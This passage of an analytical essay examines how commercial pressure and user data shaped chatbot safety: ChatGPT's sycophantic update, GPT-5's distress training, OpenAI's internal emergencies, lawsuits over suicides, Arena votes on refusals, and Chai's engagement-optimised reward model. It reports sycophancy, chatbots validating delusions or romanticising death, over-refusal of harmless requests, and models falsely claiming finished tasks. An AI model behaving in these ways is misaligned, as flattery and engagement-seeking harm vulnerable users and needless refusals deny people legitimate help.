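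This kind of correction works best for faults that are public and embarrassing. GG was less blatant than HH and stayed in use. OpenAI did not make a less validating model the default until it released GPT-5 in August. Some people also wanted the agreeable version. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, users protested that its replacement did not connect with them as well, partly because of added guardrails. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day.

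The April update is stronger evidence for the argument about data and safety than either search or coding. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on signals from users, the resulting version attracted more daily use, at least in the A/B test, and caution would have meant giving up that increase. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large it was. The increase came from making ChatGPT more pleasing, while user signals did little to improve its reasoning. That is a weaker kind of improvement than the one assumed in the flywheel argument, but it may be enough to keep people coming back.

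It is harder to show that OpenAI launched the update to collect more user data. More daily use would have brought the company both more conversations to train on and more potential subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe constant pressure to increase the number of people who use and pay for ChatGPT, and nobody they quote cites a need for training data as a reason for the launch. User data mattered earlier, when thumbs-up clicks helped shape the model that OpenAI then had to evaluate. A company that cared only about revenue might have run the same A/B test and launched the winner, but the candidates would probably have been less flattering if it had never trained on its users' approval.

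## ChatGPT from GPT-5 to the "code red": a safer model under competitive pressure

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. By the end of the year, OpenAI had trained it to respond more carefully to people in distress and had declared two internal emergencies over competition. The memos about those emergencies reached the press, and they show what OpenAI's leaders wanted from ChatGPT while they were deciding how cautious it should be.

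### Training GPT-5 to handle distress

Shortly before the launch, OpenAI admitted in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

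The largest measured change came on 3 October, when OpenAI updated the default model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses in three areas: severe mental illness such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal answers and rating the model's responses. OpenAI then trained the model to follow the guides.

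OpenAI measured the result with automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, comparing the new version of GPT-5 with the one released on 15 August. Clinicians separately compared the new version with GPT-4o.

| Area | August GPT-5, acceptable responses | October GPT-5, acceptable responses | Drop in undesired responses from GPT-4o to October GPT-5, as judged by clinicians |
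|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental illness | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI also estimated that ChatGPT's responses in everyday use fell short of the guides 65% less often than before in the first two areas, and about 80% less often for emotional reliance.

The automated scores probably make the change look bigger than it was. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, so a score of 27% does not mean that ChatGPT usually failed people with psychosis. OpenAI also wrote the guides that defined an acceptable response. The clinicians' comparison is better evidence, although any two clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable.

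Outside testers also found an improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford had found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still poor at noticing harmful patterns that build up over many exchanges. OpenAI itself reported better results for long conversations, with over 95% reliability in a set of hard cases.

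### What the caution cost

OpenAI had meant to shut down GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Users protested losing a chatbot they liked and, in some cases, felt attached to, and within days Sam Altman restored it for paying customers. He said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). The protests came before the October safety training, so they were not a reaction to it.

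The next protest was more clearly about safety. In September OpenAI began testing the routing system, and people who had chosen GPT-4o found another model answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged the "strong reactions" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). He said that ChatGPT might switch models when a message involved a sensitive or emotional topic, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if a user asked.

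Detecting distress inevitably affects people who are not in distress. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at 1.2 million people a week. If a detector caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then among a million users it would flag 1,350 people who may need help and about 10,000 who don't, so nearly nine out of ten flags would be false alarms. OpenAI accepts that it must tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases. But a user who wants to talk about a sad novel and gets a more guarded model may feel much as they would after an over-refusal.

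It is unclear how many people stopped using ChatGPT over any of this. In early 2026, 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o each day, roughly 100,000 people by Quiroz-Gutierrez's estimate. That figure understates the demand for a warmer chatbot, because free users could no longer choose GPT-4o and some paying users may have settled for its successors.

Some safety measures don't seem to drive users away. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that only becomes clear over several conversations. In internal tests, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in how much users liked everyday responses with and without the summaries. If that holds in wider use, the company won't have to drop this protection to keep users and their data.

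### The "code orange" and the promise to loosen

OpenAI grades its internal alerts by colour, with code red above code orange, according to Search Engine Journal. Turley declared a code orange in October 2025, citing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

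OpenAI could not have met that goal by bringing back GPT-4o's most loyal users, because the goal was fifty times their share of daily users. It would have had to make ChatGPT more appealing to a much larger group. Tone was one obvious way, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to a supportive chatbot than to a critical one.

In the same month, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would relax most of ChatGPT's restrictions. He wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. He said OpenAI could now loosen the restrictions safely because it had better tools for dealing with serious cases. He also promised a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

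This argument is reasonable if the tools work. A company that can identify the few people a blanket restriction protects can loosen it for everyone else without giving up any safety. But a detector works best on people who already show signs of a crisis. Someone who slowly comes to rely on a warm and agreeable chatbot may not show any for months, and the warmth may be part of the cause. The outside testers' finding about long conversations suggests that GPT-5 was weakest at recognising this kind of problem.

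OpenAI made ChatGPT's tone warmer. It took some users' preference for GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users choose a friendly style and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Its October safety figures are for an earlier version, so they cannot show whether the extra warmth made responses to distressed users worse. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but the API still offered the model, and some users tried to build a replacement with it.

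Altman's October announcement also included an "adult mode" that would write erotica for verified adults. OpenAI first planned it for December 2025, then for early 2026, and in March put it on hold indefinitely. Staff, advisers and investors had all objected, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). TechSpot reported that OpenAI also said it wanted to concentrate on other products, the same reason it had given for closing its video app, Sora.

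OpenAI gave up the adult mode even though it would probably have increased use and Grok already had a mode with looser limits on sexual content. Investors may have feared scandal or lawsuits more than they valued the extra users. The case shows that competition does not always push a company towards the policies of its least restrictive rival.

Meanwhile, OpenAI tightened its safeguards for children. It began estimating users' ages in January 2026, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely*. Misclassified adults complained, and OpenAI let them correct the error by verifying their age through an outside company, Persona. This inconvenienced paying customers, some of whom may have left rather than prove their age.

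OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models already covered suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, it also added tests for emotional reliance and for other mental health emergencies. The new tests should catch a model that confirms a delusion or encourages a user to withdraw from other people. They are less suited to catching everyday flattery, such as praise for a bad business plan, which was the most visible fault of the April update.

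### The "code red" and its call for user signals

Altman raised the alert to code red in early December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had outperformed ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) reported in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* that the Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November. According to someone briefed on OpenAI's thinking, Altman's general view of rivals was "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen."

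The alert was to last eight weeks. OpenAI postponed advertising, a larger shopping service and some work on AI agents so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT and the models behind it. In a memo obtained by The Wall Street Journal, Altman called for a faster, more reliable and more personalised chatbot that could answer a wider range of questions, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*. The last phrase might mean fewer refusals, better knowledge or both, so it is weak evidence that Altman wanted to relax safety rules.

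In a passage that bears more directly on training, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, took the request to mean relying on users' feedback instead of professionals' judgement, even at the risk of more sycophancy. That reading goes further than the quoted words, which could mean giving users' approval more weight, but could also mean filtering out flattery or measuring satisfaction weeks later. Still, OpenAI had withdrawn a model seven months earlier because users' approval had made it sycophantic, and Altman was now presenting the same kind of data as a way to catch up.

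The memo's effect is hard to determine. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in mid-December, but its head of applications, Fidji Simo, said the model had been in development for months and that the timing was not directly related to the code red. OpenAI had declared code reds before, over the Chinese company DeepSeek and over Anthropic. An employee who worked on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues that the company had been getting distracted and that the code red was good for the product.

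OpenAI denies that it is trying to hold people's attention. In its August 2025 post, it said that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked, and that return visits show it is useful. Its spokesperson later gave the Times the same defence. OpenAI also said it had changed how it uses feedback since April, and it says it balances users' feedback with expert review.

The work with clinicians supports this account. OpenAI trained the October model to encourage relationships with other people, which would be strange if its only aim were to keep users talking. The Decoder noted that in an internal strategy paper from January 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. The change did not remove every incentive for users to keep chatting, however. In one of OpenAI's published examples of a good response, a user says they like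 talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them, and then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier. A therapist might ask the same question, but it also invites the user to continue.

Expert review and user feedback seem to shape different parts of ChatGPT's behaviour. Clinicians helped decide how it should respond to a crisis, while the warmer tone of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 followed users' stated preferences. Most conversations involve no crisis, so users' preferences probably have more influence on how agreeable ChatGPT is day to day.

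### What the lawsuits allege

In November 2025, seven people or their families sued OpenAI in California. Six of the seven were adults and one was a teenager, and four had died by suicide. Their central claim was that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025). By 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

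The families' case depends heavily on whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. If it is a product, they can rely on strict liability, which makes a seller responsible for harm from a defect even if the seller was not careless. They argue that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was such a defect. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would require the families to prove negligence, a harder standard to meet. A ruling for the families would increase OpenAI's liability, giving it a stronger financial reason to be cautious.

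The case in that report is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts. These conversations took place after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o and trained its successors to handle distress. If the allegations are accurate, the newer safeguards failed in the situation they were meant for. A single case can't show how often that happens, and the overall rate of bad responses may still have fallen sharply.

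A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He was ruling on the case's overlap with the state cases, not on whether ChatGPT was to blame.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent.

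The eight states also accuse OpenAI of collecting and using children's data without proper consent, and of failing to take appropriate steps to find out whether users were children. A mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over children's data in the same week. These claims come closest to the argument that companies sacrifice safety for data, because a company with weak age checks keeps conversations that it would lose under strict ones. But even if proven, unlawful collection would not show that OpenAI kept its age checks weak in order to get the data. OpenAI also began estimating users' ages nine months before the states sued, though after years without such a system.

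### Whether OpenAI wanted data or revenue

Some of these decisions look like attempts to protect revenue. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. If it had mainly wanted conversations and reactions to train on, it would have had reason to give the model back to free users too, though it may also have wanted to avoid the cost of running an older model for everyone. OpenAI itself wrote in its August 2025 post that people who find ChatGPT helpful will want it to do more and "decide to subscribe for the long haul".

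The code red is harder to classify. To improve ChatGPT, OpenAI delayed advertising and shopping, two sources of revenue it was counting on. It gave up that income only briefly, to protect its position, and ChatGPT now carries advertising, so the delay is weaker evidence of a data motive than it first appears. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that if Google overtook OpenAI in performance, OpenAI's API business would probably die, and that a completely free Gemini could also destroy its consumer subscriptions. Even a company with no interest in user data would have good reason to act on such a threat.

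Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed the Journal's finding that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. OpenAI then missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business markets, and subscribers kept leaving. A friendlier ChatGPT might keep some of those subscribers, but it would do little to win back companies that want a better coding agent. In the business market, OpenAI also lost mainly revenue rather than training data.

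The request for "better use of user signals" is the only passage reported from either memo that directly concerns data, and it is about using data to win users. In the argument about data and safety, a company instead relaxes its rules to keep users because it needs their data. OpenAI was already collecting millions of side-by-side choices a day, so a few more users would not have changed much. If the value of data grows with the logarithm of the number of users, as in the earlier calculation, 5% more users would add only about 7% as much value as doubling the number of users. Subscription revenue, by contrast, would rise 5% with 5% more subscribers.

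## Refusals in Chatbot Arena: what users do when a model declines

In the "code red" memo, Sam Altman set a goal of reaching the top of the LM Arena leaderboard. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it is now called Arena. Visitors sometimes choose between a refusal and an answer to the same request, so their votes show how much people dislike refusals.

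### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a request, and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used in sport. It gives each AI model a strength, π, and the chance that model A beats model B is:

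P(A beats B) = π(A) / [π(A) + π(B)]

Suppose model A beats model B in three votes out of four, and B beats model C in two out of three. A is three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C. A should therefore beat C in six votes out of seven, even if voters have never compared the two directly. Arena publishes the strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, which puts A about 191 points ahead of B.

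The same arithmetic gives the most that refusals could lower a model's rating. If two models are equally good, but one refuses 10% of requests and loses all of those votes, it will win 45% of the time instead of 50%, which lowers its rating by about 35 points. If it refuses 2.7% of requests, its rating falls by about 9 points.

### How voters judge refusals

In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 Arena votes on conversations with a single request. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which matched the hand labels for 88% of responses it was not trained on.

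The classifier distinguishes ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as being unable to look up today's gold price. It also has two categories for disclaimers, where the model mentions an ethical or technical concern but still attempts the task. A response that declines the request but offers a legal alternative still counts as a refusal.

| Type of response | Share of responses | Won | Lost | Tied |
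|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Many of the ties probably come from pairs in which both models refused. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won 4% of votes and technical refusals 13%. Ethical disclaimers won 27%, so voters were much more tolerant of a warning followed by some help than of a refusal.

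The penalty also depended on the request. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. Ethical refusals won 11% of votes when the tool flagged the request and 7% when it did not. They won 15% when the request was about illegal activity. But the tool did not flag 70% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of these refusals look like over-refusals, though some may have been justified, since the tool can miss harmful requests.

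Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was also associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher. Voters may have liked the reason or alternative that longer refusals often contain.

These votes probably exaggerate how much a refusal bothers people in everyday use. Arena voters see a refusal next to another model's answer, whereas most chatbot users see only the refusal. Voters also have no reason to consider harm to anyone else.

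### Human voters and AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge answers in testing and training. In a follow-up, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch asked GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B to judge the same pairs of answers. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o judged, 27% when Llama judged, and 8% when people did.

The AI judges declared fewer ties than people did, which explains part of this gap, so the ratio of wins to losses is a fairer comparison. When people judged, ethical refusals had about one win for every six losses. They had one for every 1.6 losses when GPT-4o judged and one for every 2.2 when Llama did. The human and AI ratios were much closer for technical refusals, so the AI judges were lenient mainly towards ethical ones.

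A model trained on users' votes will therefore face more pressure to stop refusing than one trained on these AI judges' preferences. This gives a company worried about its safety margin a reason to rely less on user signals. But the AI judges are not necessarily right, because they may also reward mistaken refusals. Pasch takes no position on how often models should refuse.

### Arena as a source of user data

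Arena also gives developers data from people who may never have used their products. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models and argued that the largest companies had better access to the data and to private testing. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions can publish the one with the highest score, whose lead may be partly luck. To measure this effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them.

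Arena replied that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published its testing rules in March 2024. It also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error. It estimated that luck would add about 11 points to the score of the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. The researchers' simulation suggested a much larger boost, but Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The paper also summarizes the simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

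Even if luck hardly matters, private testing lets a company choose the version that voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But if two versions are otherwise equally good, voters will usually prefer the one that refuses less. If its refusal rate is ten percentage points lower, that could raise its Arena score by up to 35 points, nearly as much as the gap between Cohere's two larger models.

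Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena that it had customised to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. The episode shows that a company will tailor a model to win votes. It does not show that Meta relaxed a safety measure to do so, because Arena's statement does not mention refusals.

Access to the data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers that run their own models see every request Arena sends them, but those whose models run on another company's servers could often request only 20% of the data involving their models.

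To measure how much this data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with the same amount of training. With no Arena data, the model beat Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of a set of difficult requests collected from Arena. With Arena data as 30% of the training mix, it won on 42.7%, and with 70% it won on 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with the 30% mix and 65.9% with the 70% mix. Arena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided the wins, so the gain might not carry over to the leaderboard. The experiment still suggests that usage data can teach a model to handle the kinds of requests people make without making it more knowledgeable.

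Under the April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test several versions of an unreleased model, and Arena still shares the conversations from these tests to help them improve it. If the model later goes on sale, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

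A company can therefore get some user data without keeping the users, which lowers the value of each user it might lose. But Arena is a limited substitute. It needs at least 1,000 votes to rate a model and usually collects more, while ChatGPT was showing its own users millions of side-by-side comparisons a day.

Arena now also has an alignment ranking, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. These faults harm the person using the model, who has reason to object to them. The ranking gives developers more reason to fix these faults than to train models to refuse requests that would harm somebody else.

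### From a lost vote to a lost user

Losing an Arena vote does not directly harm a company. A paying customer who dislikes one refusal may keep the subscription because the chatbot is useful for other tasks.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer to measuring what developers lose when a model refuses, by checking whether people continued the conversation afterward. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the answer, so simply comparing refused requests with answered ones would be misleading. Kireyev instead used the fact that a language model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. If the requests are similar enough, any difference in whether users send another message should be due to the refusal.

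The conversations came from two public collections and covered 15 models. Some models appeared in more than one set of conversations, and 13 combinations of model and conversation set had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment sometimes made a large difference. For Koala-13b, an early open model, it shrank the gap from 21 points to 3.

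The effect fell from 17.4 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 9.8 for the January 2024 version, and was close to zero for GPT-4.1-mini, a newer model. It could also vary between users of the same model. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 in a sample with more risky requests.

In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, 78% of the non-empty messages users sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. The users who sent these messages stayed and produced more data, although much of it would be more useful for training a misuse detector than a helpful assistant.

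If a chatbot refused 27 of every 1,000 opening requests, the rate of ethical refusals in Pasch's data, the main estimates of a 3 to 17 point drop would mean roughly one to five extra conversations ending per 1,000. Kireyev did not measure whether those users came back the next day, rephrased the request in a new chat or switched to a competitor. The conversations also came from research sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, who may react differently from ordinary customers.

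There is much less evidence on longer-term departures. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single failure to make progress. This suggests people can give up on a chatbot quickly, but the failures were not safety refusals, and some customers might have left anyway.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations, which are false answers presented as fact. However, seeing refusals did not significantly change their satisfaction with the AI's other responses. If that is also true of everyday use, an occasional refusal may annoy people without putting them off the product.

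Refusals could matter more for people who make many risky requests. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena votes to model how refusals affect market shares. In their model, strict rules at companies with closed models helped weaker open models compete for risky requests, and a uniform rule for everyone could strengthen the closed models' position. These are predictions from votes, not records of customers switching, but they suggest that how much market share a company loses by refusing depends heavily on whether a competitor will answer the same request.

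### Making refusals less costly

A company can often make cautious responses more acceptable to users without giving up much safety. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. These reactions were almost the same whether or not the user had a harmful motive.

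OpenAI built a similar idea into GPT-5, which it describes in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The company previously trained models to comply with or refuse a request based on whether it seemed harmful. This works badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, because the user's intention is often unclear. Safe-completion training focuses on whether the response is safe instead. The model first learns to reason about written safety policies, and reinforcement learning then rewards helpfulness and penalises unsafe content according to its severity. The model also earns reward for indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

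A simple model of such a reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. Suppose the tenant from the earlier examples asks how to force the lock on the boiler room. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, giving a reward of 0.30. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, giving 0.10. Advice on reaching the landlord or an emergency engineer might score 0.6 and 0.95, giving 0.57, so training would favour that answer.

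OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. GPT-5 was safer on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, its failures were less severe, and it was considerably more helpful. This supports the argument that a company can keep more users without becoming less careful. The two models differ in other ways too, but OpenAI also reported gains in controlled experiments.

The method still depends on how strictly the developer grades harm. If OpenAI raised the safety score for the lock instructions from 0.3 to 0.7, those instructions would earn the highest reward. The company would have lowered its standard while still using safe completions. Some later research tries to keep a firmer limit. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, aims to add explanations and constructive alternatives without changing when a model refuses.

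### Fewer mistakes or a lower standard

A fall in refusals can come from better judgement or from tolerating more harm. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its developer considers two changes to the filter:

| Filter | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| Same filter, set less strictly | 80 | 90 | 170 |
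| More accurate filter | 90 | 80 | 170 |

Either change would cut refusals by 120, and users might be equally pleased with both. But the less strict filter lets through 20 harmful requests instead of 10. An outside observer can't tell the two changes apart using Arena votes or a count of refusals. They would need to know both how often the chatbot refuses harmless requests and how often it helps with harmful ones. Safe completions make the second rate harder to measure, because someone has to judge how dangerous each partial answer is.

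System cards, the reports that developers publish about tests of their models, often cover both kinds of error. Anthropic's cards from 2026 show that the two do not always change in the same direction. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Claude Code, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, which is what a stricter setting would produce. Fable 5 had very low rates of over-refusal on user wellbeing, bias and topics covered by Anthropic's usage policy. But Anthropic also found that some of the model's responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse, which it largely dealt with by changing Claude's system prompt.

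Fable 5's filters for dangerous subjects were much stricter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of its tasks went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. With this fallback, the user still gets an answer when Fable 5 refuses. But Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure, so the filters made Fable 5 look worse in a public comparison.

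Anthropic then reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, although its filters were still more likely to intervene than those of Opus 5. The company kept a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because Fable 5.1 was more capable in that area, and accepted that the filters would still block some harmless work. It had found no jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) of critical severity.

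## Companion chatbots: Chai and Character.AI

Companion apps offer chatbots that play friends, lovers, therapists or fictional characters. Programmers want a coding agent to finish a job, but people use companions for the conversation itself, so a longer conversation looks like a sign of a better product. Companies therefore want the chat to continue. Training a chatbot to hold people's attention is almost the same as improving it, at least by the companies' own measures, and a safety measure that interrupts the conversation damages the product.

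### Chai's experiment on live users

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an unusually frank account of this kind of training. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the team tried to build chatbots that users would return to. The team took its labels from users' behaviour because paid raters were slow and expensive, and might struggle to judge how engaging a response was.

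A response counted as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. With a minimum of two, the last two responses in every conversation counted as failures and all the earlier ones as successes. The team also treated each press of the button for getting a different response as a sign of dissatisfaction.

The team used these labels to train a small reward model to predict whether a response would engage the user. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four responses, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted engagement. The team did not retrain the chatbot itself, a six-billion-parameter model that had learned its style from novels.

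The researchers then ran A/B tests on the app's users. In the most detailed one, they gave each version of the chatbot to a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared the results with those of a group that had no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different response | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
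| The user will not ask for a different response | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and the paper does not give the starting level. If 10% of new users had still been active after a month, the best version would have kept about 13%, or 30 more people per thousand. This effect on users is much larger than any Cursor reported for its coding agent.

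The version that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Avoiding responses that users disliked improved retention more than prolonging the chat did, so a companion company can keep users loyal without maximising the length of each session. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later Chai paper, still measured engagement as the average time spent per visiting user, because retention might not match what the researchers were interested in.

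The 2023 experiment measured no outcomes related to users' wellbeing, and its labels were obviously biased against responses that end a conversation. When a user writes after midnight that they ought to sleep, a reply of "good night" counts as a failure if the user then leaves. So does a response that persuades a distressed user to put down the phone and call a friend. Meta's model had learned to say "bye" because users gave hearts to farewells, whereas a model trained on Chai's labels would learn to avoid them. The button for a different response gives some protection against a chatbot that annoys people, but a lonely user who enjoys being kept awake has no reason to press it. The paper does not report whether the chosen responses became clingier.

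### How much each conversation was worth to Chai

Irvine and colleagues also found that each tenfold increase in training examples from user data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added only 5. The gain was still growing at 24 million examples, and the team hoped to build a "data fly-wheel" by retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

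This is good evidence for the first two links of the flywheel argument, that usage data improves the product and that the improvement keeps users. But the gain was logarithmic in the amount of data, as it was for search. Losing 0.5% of the examples, the same share as in the earlier strict-filter scenario, would reduce the gain in conversation length by about 0.02 percentage points. Losing a tenth of them would reduce it by about half a point. For comparison, when the researchers delayed each response by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

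Computing power could also substitute for data. When the chatbot drafted eight responses instead of four, conversations grew another 6.9% longer, about the gain the formula predicts from four times as many examples, but the chatbot cost twice as much to run. A company in Chai's position would want millions of conversations, but it would have little reason to relax a safety rule just to collect the last few per cent of them. It would have more reason to do so to keep the users themselves, who might subscribe or watch advertisements.

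### Character.AI and its users' conversations

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google researchers, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users could talk to imitations of Harry Potter or Elon Musk, or design characters of their own. According to *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (刘, 2026), the characters had received more than two billion messages by March 2023, half of them in the previous month. In March 2023, a16z led a $150 million investment that valued the company at $1 billion.

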